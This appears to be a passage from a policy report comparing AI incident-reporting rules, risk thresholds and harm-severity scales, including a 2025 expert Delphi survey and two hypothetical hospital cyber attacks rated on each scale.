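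Incidents can also arise from interactions between systems. *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) objects that the draft guidelines on Article 73 assume an incident involves one system and one occurrence. It cites the "Flash Crash" of 2010, when automated trading programs reacted to one another and wiped nearly $1 trillion off market prices within minutes. An investigator who examined each program separately might find that it worked as its owner intended. The paper also mentions a cyber attack in which the attackers divided the work into tasks that looked harmless, so no single task would clearly have been reportable.

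This objection applies less to the OECD's terms, which cover a "series of events" and "one or more AI systems". Perset and Aranda say that small incidents can add up to a serious one, and the OECD's reporting form has a field for interactions between systems. But the OECD has no rule for how similar the incidents must be, how close together in time, or how many it takes. The Code lets a provider put several similar serious incidents in one report, which reduces paperwork but doesn't change the grade.

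The Hugging Face case was simpler because one company ran all the agents and could investigate them. If interactions between three companies' agents had caused the damage, each company could have reported its own part as minor or decided that it had nothing to report. Fernández Ashman and colleagues therefore want a formal way for users, researchers and whistleblowers to report such cases.

Some harms continue without a clear beginning or end. Gomez and colleagues cite OpenAI's estimate that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, or around 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. That figure doesn't show how many of them the chatbot harmed, since some would have had the same problems without it. But if the chatbot worsened the problems of even 1% of them, that would be about 5,000 people, and each conversation might look too minor to report.

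For such cases, Gomez and colleagues propose a method that banks use for fraud. A bank expects some losses, sets a tolerance, and acts when losses exceed it. An AI provider could track signs of distress among its users and alert an authority when the rate, severity or distribution changes abnormally. This avoids a permanent alarm, but a trigger based only on change uses the existing level of harm as its baseline, so it would never go off for a product that harmed 5,000 people every week.

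A fixed limit would catch that provider, but regulators would first need comparable measurements. OpenAI's estimate counts users with signs of a mental health problem. Anthropic studied 1.5 million conversations with its Claude models for signs that they could severely "disempower" the user, and found these in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations. The two companies measured different problems in different units, so the figures don't show which company's product does more harm.

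## Proposals for a shared scale, 2024 to 2026

Figures in different units can be compared by converting them into harm, such as deaths or money lost. Since 2024, researchers have proposed several ways to do this for AI risks that have not yet materialised. They broadly agree that society, not AI companies, should decide how much harm is acceptable, but they disagree about how far today's estimates of harm can be relied on.

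### From a limit on risk to a test score

In 2024, companies were starting to say which abilities would make a model too dangerous, but not how much risk they would accept. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposed filling this gap with risk thresholds, or limits on the likelihood and severity of harm. For example, a threshold might limit how many percentage points a model may add to the chance of a cyber attack that costs more than a given sum.

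They did not want to abolish capability thresholds. A limit on risk concerns what people actually care about, but a model's abilities are much easier to test. They therefore suggested using the first to set the second:

1. Decide how much risk is acceptable.
2. Build a risk model, which traces the paths from a model's abilities to harm.
3. Find the level of ability at which the estimated risk would pass the limit, and put the capability threshold there.

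Suppose a government decides that a model may add at most a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of an attack that kills more than 1,000 people. Analysts estimate that 20 groups a year try to make a pathogen capable of this and that one in ten of them would get past the model's safeguards, so the model would help two groups a year. The model stays within the limit if its help raises each group's chance of success by no more than 1 in 20,000. The capability threshold is the test result that corresponds to this increase.

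If there were 200 such groups instead of 20, the permitted increase would be only 1 in 200,000. The last step is even less certain, because nobody has a reliable way to convert a test result into an attacker's chance of success. For this reason, Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds to inform decisions but not determine them. If a company has good reason to distrust the risk estimate, it might keep a capability threshold that looks too high according to that estimate.

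Koessler and colleagues observed that companies mostly asked whether an ability could lead to a disaster, not how likely the disaster was, which can make a threshold too strict. Even a rough estimate of that likelihood would help, and better methods for estimating it have since appeared. Ziosi and colleagues mention work by Wisakanto and colleagues (2025), who adapted systematic methods used in nuclear power and aviation to identify and analyse risks.

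Deaths and dollars are attractive units for a common scale mainly because they apply to every danger. Without a shared unit, a company might set its hacking threshold where the yearly chance of 1,000 deaths is 1 in 100 and its biology threshold where the chance is 1 in 10,000, and never notice the difference.

Fixing a limit in advance also stops a company from deciding that an estimate is acceptable after seeing it. But a company that can't change the limit may be tempted to lower the estimate instead. Koessler and colleagues suggest one remedy, which is to split a biological attack into stages, from the first idea to the release of the weapon, and have different people assess each. This hides the overall result from the assessors but does not remove a bias they share. If five assessors each lower their figure by a fifth, the overall estimate, which is the product of the five, falls by about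 two-thirds. The paper also recommends outside assessors, who seem more important than the splitting.

### The small print of a limit

A number such as "1 in 10,000" means little until someone specifies which events it covers. American regulators used to limit the risks from debris, toxic gas and blast in a rocket launch to 30 in a million each. They later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined, about the same total. An AI company that divided "cyber attacks" into three risks and applied the original limit to each would triple the total risk it allowed.

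The period a risk limit covers also matters. Twelve months would suit a company's yearly planning but could miss a biological attack, because the weapon may take several years to develop. Nuclear regulators in the United States count people within a mile of a plant for one limit and within 50 miles for another. Limits for AI models can't use distance this way, because a model's users and their victims can be anywhere.

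Someone then has to choose the number, and Koessler and colleagues found three usual methods: infer it from risks people already take (such as driving), copy it from another industry, or weigh costs against benefits. Most regulators seem to have copied it from another industry. Copying works well for the risk to one individual, where many regulators use a yearly chance of death of 1 in a million, but badly for large accidents. The paper cites a survey in which the acceptable yearly chance of an accident with 1,000 deaths ranged from 1 in a million, for the transport of dangerous substances in Britain, to 1 in 100 billion, for fixed installations and tunnels in Switzerland. An AI regulator who copied the British figure instead of the Swiss one would accept 100,000 times as much risk.

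Weighing costs against benefits avoids this problem but requires a measure of benefit. Shipping regulators borrowed one from aviation that uses company revenue to estimate what society gains for each death it risks. Revenue could understate the benefit of an AI model, which might contribute to a basic scientific discovery that earns its developer almost nothing.

### The Oxford convening of June 2025

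A year later, experts brought together by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative wanted a "gold standard" for risk tiers to replace the divergent approaches then in use. They ranked the possible methods, putting quantitative estimates of likelihood and severity first. Where the evidence doesn't allow such estimates, they said tiers should be based on scenarios, and where scenarios are impossible too, on capabilities.

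Caputo and colleagues thought cyber attacks were the best place to start using numbers. Security specialists have long experience of measuring these attacks, which provides a baseline for detecting an increase. Small harms should also come before large ones, because a model will be able to break into weak systems before strong ones, and existing reporting systems will pick up many of the early cases. A biological attack may not be preceded by smaller incidents like these.

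Capabilities come last for three reasons. A model's abilities can be uneven, so a test may miss the dangerous ones. A test result also doesn't show how much harm would follow if the safeguards failed. Finally, the result is only a lower bound on what the model can do, since a more skilful user may get more out of it than the testers did.

The EU's Code of Practice, published a month later, has nearly the opposite order, with capabilities first and risk estimates as an optional addition. Koessler and colleagues also wanted companies to rely mainly on capability thresholds for now. The disagreement is partly about timing, because Caputo and colleagues expect capability tests to remain the basis of assessment and want to add information about attackers and defences.

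With that addition, a model's tier could rise even if its abilities stayed the same. If someone discovered a new way around the model's safeguards, the expected harm would rise. Under the Oxford approach, the model would then move up a tier and need further protection, even years after its release. Caputo and colleagues would also have developers classify a model before training, based on a forecast, and again at several later points. They would include a margin for error in each classification, with a larger margin in higher tiers.

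The convening produced only illustrative tiers for the scale: "acceptable", "risky", "dangerous" and "unacceptable", with no numerical thresholds between them. Participants left open how society should choose its risk tolerance, though the memo mentions surveys of the people affected as a possible start. They also left open how to divide harms with no natural unit into tiers and how to weigh benefits against risks.

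Another open question was what a tier should require of developers. One option is a risk budget, under which a developer may choose any safeguards that bring the estimated risk to the limit or below. If the limit is 1 in 10,000 and the estimate is 4 in 10,000, any combination that removes three-quarters of the risk will do, and the developer will look for the cheapest. Alternatively, a regulator could prescribe safeguards for each tier. This is less flexible but doesn't require knowing whether a filter removes three-quarters of the risk or one-quarter.

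### A five-level scale in use

The proposals so far had methods but few boundaries. A survey of experts needs boundaries, because otherwise two people who answer "10%" may be thinking of different disasters. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, therefore gave 272 experts from 37 countries a scale with five levels and ten kinds of harm, adapted from CSET's harm framework and related work. Two of the ten are easy to put in numbers:

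| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | No injuries or minor ones | Under $10,000 |
| 2. Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million |
| 3. Substantial | 1–99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
| 4. Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
| 5. Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more |

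The first version of the scale put the boundary of "catastrophic" at $10 billion, but experts who tested it thought this was too low, partly because some of the risks already cause more damage than that every year. The researchers raised the boundary to $100 billion but left a gap below it, so a loss of $50 billion, for example, doesn't fall under any level.

The scale also implies a surprisingly low dollar value per life at its top level. Level 4 begins at about 100 casualties or $100 million, which is $1 million per casualty, while level 5 begins at a million deaths or $100 billion, which is $100,000 per death. By contrast, the implied value rises with severity in Britain's National Risk Register, and California's threshold implies $20 million per victim. An event can therefore reach level 5 much more easily through financial losses than through deaths.

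The survey was a Delphi study, in which experts answer separately, read one another's anonymous answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. It ran in three rounds from September to November 2025, and 214 people completed all three. The experts rated only those of the 24 risks they said they knew about. For each one, they divided 100 points among the five levels of harm according to how likely they thought each level was between 2025 and 2030. If a risk could cause several kinds of harm, they were to use the highest level that any of those harms reached, according to MIT FutureTech, which ran the study with the University of Queensland.

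The experts did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", governments and organisations continue their existing practices but add no new measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. These are the results for the five risks with the highest average severity:

| Risk | Average severity, out of 5 | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual (95% interval) | Chance with pragmatic mitigations |
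|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyber attacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics (a race between developers or states) | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 5–10% |

Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. With mitigations, five remained above 10%: the three in the table at 11% or 12%, environmental harm (12%), and inequality and unemployment (11%). No risk fell below 5%. Average severity fell by about half a point or a little less for every risk. The researchers described the mitigations in only one sentence, so experts may have imagined quite different policies.

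### How to read the percentages

The intervals in the table show how uncertain the average is, not how far the experts disagreed. If 80 out of 100 experts gave a catastrophe a 2% chance and the other 20 gave it 42%, the average would be 10%, which none of them believed. Saeri and colleagues report a similar disagreement, which their study did not resolve. The experts' typical severity scores cluster around "substantial", but the experts differ sharply on how many points to put on "catastrophic".

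The number of experts also varied widely by risk. Only 34 claimed expertise in environmental harm, one of the five risks that stayed above 10%, compared with 163 for AI systems' lack of transparency. The scale has no category for one of the 24 risks, harm to AI systems themselves. The researchers advise against reading much into the ratings for that risk and left it out of their main charts.

The percentages can't simply be combined, because the risks overlap. A model that helps to design a weapon, for example, could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 85% only if the risks were independent. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) warns against adding the percentages up into a single figure.

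A larger difficulty is that "catastrophic" covers so many outcomes. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may have concentrated on one kind of harm, such as financial loss, because it was easier to quantify. Some experts also seem to have added up losses over several years. One doubted that mitigations could keep the cost of discriminatory AI under $20 billion a year, which over five years would come to $100 billion, the boundary of the top level. Such steady losses are serious, but most readers don't picture them when they hear of a 10% chance of catastrophe.

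Specialists in a danger may also overestimate it. The researchers note that in long-range forecasting, domain experts often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than people with a record of accurate forecasts do. Participants in an earlier forecasting tournament estimated only a 0.01% to 0.35% chance of a catastrophe by 2030, but the tournament counted an event as a catastrophe only if it killed about 800 million people. The two results can't settle which group is right because they use different scales, so a common scale would be useful.

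The study is therefore better evidence about the order of the risks than about their absolute size, and even the order is uncertain. When the experts could each name the three risks that worried them most, no more than 27% chose any one risk. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth by this measure but twentieth by severity.

### Is a 10% chance of catastrophe "intolerable"?

Airia's *What 272 AI Experts Think You Should Be Worried About* (2026), a blog post by a company that sells AI management software, makes a stronger claim about these figures. It states that frameworks "including ISO 31000 and the NIST AI RMF" treat a 10% chance of catastrophic harm over five years as intolerable.

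Neither document contains such a limit, since both largely leave organisations to decide how much risk is tolerable. Koessler and colleagues had already pointed out that NIST, in its framework, tells companies to define their risk tolerance but gives little guidance on how.

The claim appears to embellish the study's statement that "many risk-governance frameworks" would treat such a risk as intolerable. The study's two references for this are about safety guidelines for American dams. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by the same team, changes "many" to "most established" and names no framework. The study describes 10% as a reference level for comparing the risks, "not an objective threshold".

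The weaker claim, that safety regulators would not accept such a risk, is better supported. A 10% chance over five years is about 2.1% a year. That is roughly 200 times the yearly chance that the British transport criteria treat as unacceptable for an accident with 1,000 deaths, and the top level of the Delphi scale starts at a million deaths. Neil Thompson, who directs MIT FutureTech, made a similar comparison with nuclear power and aviation.

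Britain's workplace-safety regulator limits the chance of an accident that kills 50 or more people to 1 in 5,000 a year, but this limit applies to a single site. A hundred sites at the limit would together have about a 2% yearly chance of such an accident. The experts estimated the risk from a whole category of AI harm across every developer in the world, so a fair comparison requires a limit for a whole industry. Limits on deaths also don't apply if the catastrophe is a financial loss of $100 billion with no deaths.

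Even after these corrections, a 2% yearly chance of a million deaths would be far above what safety regulators normally accept, but the study doesn't show that the experts expected deaths.

### What stands in the way of agreement

Ziosi and colleagues sort the open problems in managing risks from the most capable AI into three groups: those on which scientists have not reached a consensus, those where the practice of AI developers conflicts with established risk management, and those where people agree on what to do but don't do it properly. More research would help with the first group but not much with the third.

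Using capability as a stand-in for harm belongs mainly in the second group, because the established methods estimate harm itself. Harm also depends on how many people want to misuse the model, how competent they are and how well their targets can defend themselves.

Missing data is both a scientific and a practical problem. There have been few serious incidents to learn from, so estimates rely on models and expert judgement. The information that does exist is split between developers, who know what their models can do and how customers use them, and governments, which have intelligence about hostile groups and weak points in infrastructure. In the pathogen example, a company could supply the test result and perhaps the share of attackers who get past its safeguards, but probably not the number of groups. Caputo and colleagues want bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute to supply that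 number.

Even with perfect data, companies would still disagree about which baseline to compare a new model with. Koessler and colleagues add that an increase in risk should be expressed in absolute terms, not as a percentage, since 5% more deaths from heart attacks is far worse than 5% more deaths from shark attacks.

Harms to rights are harder to place on the scale. Caputo and colleagues regard damage to fundamental rights and to the information environment as inherently qualitative. The Delphi scale includes such harms by describing them in words. It puts "breakdown of democratic institutions and authoritarian takeover" at level 4, the same level as an accident with 100 deaths. Only "global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in" reaches level 5, alongside a million deaths. Saeri and colleagues concede that lock-in might be closer to 100 million deaths. Many people would disagree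 with both comparisons, and some would object to comparing such harms with deaths at all.

A limit on deaths can take fairness into account. American oil and gas facilities must meet stricter limits near schools, hospitals and prisons, where people are especially vulnerable. An AI regulator could likewise set stricter limits for risks to children. Such limits protect particular people from physical harm, but they do not provide a way to compare deaths with other kinds of harm, such as the loss of a vote.

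The question of who sets the tolerance doesn't fit well into any of the three groups, because it isn't a gap in science and following a standard more carefully wouldn't settle it. Koessler and colleagues call regulators the most legitimate actors to define risk thresholds, and Caputo and colleagues say that public deliberation and governments should answer the question. Experts in the Delphi study judged AI users and the public most vulnerable to AI risks, but assigned most of the responsibility for reducing them to AI developers and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. This is a reason not to let developers set the tolerance, since they would be deciding how much danger other people must live with.

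The experts could estimate a risk, but they had no mandate to accept one on the public's behalf. Of those who gave their employer, nine worked for a leading AI company and 12 for a government. About 79% of those who gave a region came from Europe or North America.

### Should anyone standardise now?

Opponents of early standardisation can point out that the boundaries between severity levels change quickly. The Delphi study's financial threshold changed tenfold after a test with six people. The change caused no problems because the scale was still a draft, but if the original threshold had been written into law, companies would have built their procedures around the wrong number.

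An official scale could also make weak estimates look more reliable than they are. A company that calculates a risk of 0.8 in 10,000 against a limit of 1 in 10,000 seems to have shown that its model is safe, even if the true risk could be a hundred times higher. A regulator would need considerable expertise, and perhaps its own estimate, to check the calculation. Ziosi and colleagues worry that separate efforts to improve risk management may rest on flawed assumptions and duplicate one another. They deliberately propose no solutions, and start by listing the unsolved problems and who should work on them.

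The best reply to calls for waiting is that a company already decides how much risk to accept for everyone else each time it releases a model, whether or not it writes the level down. Koessler and colleagues argue that because the choice is difficult, work on it should start early, to leave time for a proper discussion. They also argue that a limit on risk stays useful longer than a list of required safeguards. If the limit is 1 in 10,000, developers can replace an outdated filter with a better one without any change in the rule.

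This reply makes a convincing case for discussing tolerance, but a weaker one for writing a binding number into law. The limit may remain suitable over time, but the estimates that companies compare with it are still poor. Koessler and colleagues acknowledge this when they say that risk thresholds should not yet determine decisions on their own.

The strength of the objection that the science is immature also depends on what one wants to standardise. The objection is strong against a common test score and fairly strong against a common limit on probability. It hardly applies to common severity levels for deaths and money, because discoveries about AI won't change what those quantities mean. Setting those levels requires agreement, which Saeri and colleagues suggest seeking through a separate Delphi study on the severity scale itself.

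Common levels would not make companies equally careful, but if companies also published their estimates, governments and the public could see which of them accepted more risk.

Sceptics might answer that someone would attach limits to the levels before the estimates were good enough. That could well happen, since people who see a row marked "catastrophic" are likely to want a rule about it. A standards body could reduce the danger by publishing the levels without any rule on which risks are acceptable and setting a date for their revision. It would still have to decide whether to include harms to rights. The scale would be easier to agree on without them, but leaving them out would encourage companies to concentrate on harms they can count. If the body included them, it would have to defend comparisons like the one between an authoritarian takeover and 100 deaths.

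## Two hypothetical events rated on the scales in use in December 2026

Rating the same harm on all the existing scales shows directly how far they agree. In both hypothetical events, criminals use a general-purpose model to shut down hospital computer systems. In Event A, 60 people die and the cost is $2 billion. In Event B, the attack reaches far more hospitals, 1,200 people die and the cost is $30 billion. Investigators don't yet know how closely the criminals supervised the model in either case.

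The table assumes that a dollar is worth about 75 pence, that the model's provider has signed the EU's Code of Practice, and that the victims live where each scale applies. The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) covers risks to the UK and its interests, but according to the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*, officials focus on domestic effects even when the event happens abroad. An attack that killed 1,200 people in American hospitals might therefore score quite low on the register. MIL-STD-882E, the US military standard, deals with accidents involving military equipment, so its categories apply here only by analogy.

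| Scale | Boundaries applied | Event A | Event B | Open to interpretation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIL-STD-882E | Top category from one death or $10 million | Catastrophic (top of 4) | Catastrophic (top of 4) | No |
| UK National Risk Register | Level 3: 41–200 deaths. Level 4: billions of pounds. Level 5: over 1,000 deaths or tens of billions | Significant (4 of 5) | Catastrophic (5 of 5) | A: yes, how officials combine the scores |
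| California's SB 53 and New York's amended RAISE Act | Over 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident with a listed kind of conduct | Catastrophic | Catastrophic | Both: human oversight, and what counts as one incident |
| OpenAI's "severe harm" | Thousands dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Below | Below | B: yes, the number of grave injuries |
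| Anthropic's "catastrophic risk" | Plain meaning, for example fundamental destabilisation of global systems | Below | Probably below | B: yes, no number |
| OECD terms | Serious incident: one death. Disaster: may test or exceed a community's capacity to cope | Serious incident | Serious incident or disaster | Both: local resources |
| Code, Measure 9.3 | 2 days: irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. 5 days: serious cybersecurity breach. 10 days: death | 5 days | 5 days | Both: 2 days if the disruption is irreversible |
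| Delphi scale | Level 3: 1–99 casualties. Level 4: up to 1 million deaths, or $100 million to $10 billion. Level 5: over 1 million deaths, or $100 billion or more | Severe (4 of 5) | Severe (4 of 5) | B: yes, its cost falls between two levels |

Event A is in the top category of the military standard and one step below the top on the British and Delphi scales. It can count as a catastrophe under California law, but it is too small to meet either company's definition.

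The scales also distinguish poorly between the two events, although Event B kills 20 times as many people and costs 15 times as much. Only the British register is likely to put them at different levels, though the OECD's terms might also separate them. The military standard puts any event with at least one death in its top category, and both events fall short of the companies' definitions. Level 4 of the Delphi scale runs from about 100 casualties to a million deaths.

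### What the ratings depend on

On the British register, Event A's 60 deaths belong at level 3 and its cost of about £1.5 billion at level 4. The UK government's 2026 guide gives most weight to the most severe consequences, which points to level 4. If officials averaged the scores instead, as they did in 2015, the low scores for dimensions such as the environment would lower Event A's overall score.

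Event A could also rate higher than 4, because the register scores damage to essential services separately from deaths and money. In 2026 officials raised the failure of the water supply to level 5 after finding that it would affect essential services much more than they had expected. A long closure of hospitals might raise Event A's score in the same way. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the 2026 register rates a cyber attack on water infrastructure as only "moderate", even though recovery could take several months. Event A would therefore rate above the government's worst plausible version of that attack.

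In California, both events qualify if the criminals let the model choose its targets and break in by itself, but probably not if a gang member approved every step.

The definition also requires a single incident. If Event A consisted of separate break-ins at 12 hospitals, with five deaths at each, a court might treat each break-in as its own incident. It would then find no catastrophe, because the average cost per hospital would be about $167 million. Event B could fall short for the same reason if it were spread over 120 hospitals, with ten deaths and $250 million in costs at each. New York's amended definition, which takes effect in January 2027, would lead to the same results. The version New York first passed had a threshold of 100 people, so Event A could have qualified under it only through property damage.

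Even the number of deaths may be uncertain, since hospital patients are often seriously ill before an attack. If investigators could attribute only 45 of the 60 deaths to Event A, the California result would depend on the $2 billion. Some of that might be the cost of cancelled operations, which a court might not accept as damage to or loss of property.

Event A falls far short of OpenAI's definition, and Event B falls short by less. If "thousands" begins at 2,000, Event B is 800 people below the threshold, which it would reach if 800 survivors had grave injuries. Its cost is less than a sixth of $200 billion, the lowest sum that fits "hundreds of billions".

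Event A's rating on the OECD scale depends on where the hospitals are, so the event might be a disaster in Iceland but only a serious incident in Germany.

Under the Code, the breach triggers the five-day deadline, so that deadline would apply even if every patient survived. It would shorten to two days if the attack irreversibly damaged critical infrastructure, for example by destroying medical records that had no backup.

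On the Delphi scale, which Saeri and colleagues built for their survey of experts, "hospitals unable to function" is an example of level 3. Event A's deaths also belong at level 3, and only its cost raises it to level 4 ("severe"). Any privacy breach that affects more than a million people is also level 4, so if the criminals had copied 1.1 million patients' records, Event A would be at that level even with no deaths. Event B's cost of $30 billion falls in the gap between levels 4 and 5, but its deaths are enough for level 4.

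### Schemes that cannot rate an event

The table omits the EU's use classes and the companies' capability thresholds because neither depends on how many people an event kills. It includes OpenAI and Anthropic only because their frameworks also describe the harm they are meant to prevent.

A use class depends on what a system is for. If the criminals used an ordinary chatbot, it is subject to the same transparency duties after the attack as before, whether the attack killed no one or 1,200 people.

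A capability threshold depends on what a model can do, which the amount of harm doesn't establish. A mediocre model could cause Event A if the hospitals ran outdated software, while a very capable one might kill nobody if the staff could switch to paper records within an hour.

An event can still provide evidence about a model. If the model found unknown flaws in many well-defended hospital networks and exploited them by itself, OpenAI might have to rate it Critical. The evidence for that rating would be the break-ins, regardless of how many patients died.

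### The same words for different things

Several labels in these schemes are ordinary English words, which makes it easy to assume that they correspond.

| Word | One use | Another use |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | Second of four severity categories in MIL-STD-882E | Higher of OpenAI's two capability levels |
| High | Strictest class of system that the EU AI Act permits | Lower of OpenAI's two capability levels |
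| Severe | Level 4 of 5 on the Delphi scale, which includes Event A | The harm OpenAI's framework aims to prevent, which excludes Event A |
| Moderate | Level 3 of 5 on the British register | Lowest of Meta's three levels |

A defence contractor might have to use both meanings of "critical" in one document. For example, it could build a program for ordering office supplies on GPT-6 Astra, which has OpenAI's top cybersecurity rating, Critical. If a fault made the program order $50,000 worth of the wrong paper, the loss would be "negligible" under MIL-STD-882E, two categories below "critical".

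Ratings based on the two meanings of "high" can differ just as much. A program that ranks job applicants is high-risk in the EU because of its use, even if its model is too weak to reach OpenAI's High level in any area. A customer-service chatbot that runs on Astra may have only transparency duties as an application, although the model's provider has separate duties.

"Catastrophic" has the widest range. On the scales in the table, it can begin at one death, at 51 people dead or seriously injured, at just over 1,000 deaths, or at more than a million. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a chapter of an AI safety textbook, sets a still higher threshold, calling a risk catastrophic when it affects about 10% of the world's population, or roughly 800 million people, and recovery remains possible. Neither event affects anywhere near that many people. Not all of the chapter's examples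 fit the figure, however. One is a cyber attack that cripples a single nation's financial systems or critical infrastructure, but only India and China have that many inhabitants.

A label can also change its meaning between editions of the same scheme. The British register of 2020 described cyber attacks on infrastructure as a "minor" risk that would cost tens of millions of pounds, according to ITPro's *Threat of cyber attacks to national security*. A later edition rated them "moderate". On the 2025 scale, a cost of tens of millions is "limited", so comparing labels across editions also requires checking the boundaries of each level.

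### Mappings between the scales

No published table seems to convert ratings between these scales. Stelling and colleagues compare company practices with the draft EU Code, but do not compare how much harm corresponds to each level.

The Frontier Model Forum came closest to a mapping in June 2025, when it grouped its members' terms. It treated Amazon's "Critical Capability Thresholds", Google's "Critical Capability Levels" and the "Capability Thresholds" of Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft as one type, based on abilities alone. It placed Meta's Moderate, High and Critical levels with the thresholds for release or further training, along with the other companies' checks on whether their safeguards are good enough.

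This grouping shows what each threshold is for, but not how demanding it is. Two companies' thresholds could be of the same type even if one is met when a model can help a biology graduate and the other only when it can replace a world expert. The grouping also predates Anthropic's new policy of February 2026.

The Delphi scale uses a different kind of mapping, which places ten kinds of harm on the same five levels. Even deaths and money can put the same event on different levels. Event A's deaths are within level 3, but its cost is 20 times that level's upper limit.

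Someone could still build a conversion table from the published boundaries. For deaths alone, levels 1 and 2 of the British register correspond to level 3 of the Delphi scale, British level 3 to Delphi level 3 or 4, British level 4 to Delphi level 4, and British level 5 to Delphi level 4 or 5. The table would never rank a smaller number of deaths above a larger one, but it would lose detail. Converting from Delphi to British levels is less precise, because an event at Delphi level 4 could be at British level 3, 4 or 5. All of these levels correspond to the top category of MIL-STD-882E, so that category can't be converted back to a specific level on either scale.

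Once money counts as well, even the order can change. Suppose that a faulty navigation program sinks a ferry, which kills 60 people and costs $50 million, and that a faulty software update stops several car factories, which harms nobody and costs $110 million:

| | British register | Delphi scale |
|---|---|---|
| Ferry | Level 3, because of the deaths | Level 3 |
| Factories | Level 2, at about £83 million | Level 4, because of the cost |

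The British register ranks the ferry accident as worse than the factory stoppage, while the Delphi scale ranks them the other way round. No conversion table can turn one set of overall levels into the other and keep both rankings, because the two scales weigh lives against money differently.

Rating an event on each scale from its facts works better than converting a rating from one scale to another. Readers can work out most of the ratings in the first table from the number of deaths and injuries, the cost, the place and how much the attackers supervised the model, but they can't work out those facts from the word "catastrophic". It would therefore help if the OECD's reporting form required figures for deaths and losses.
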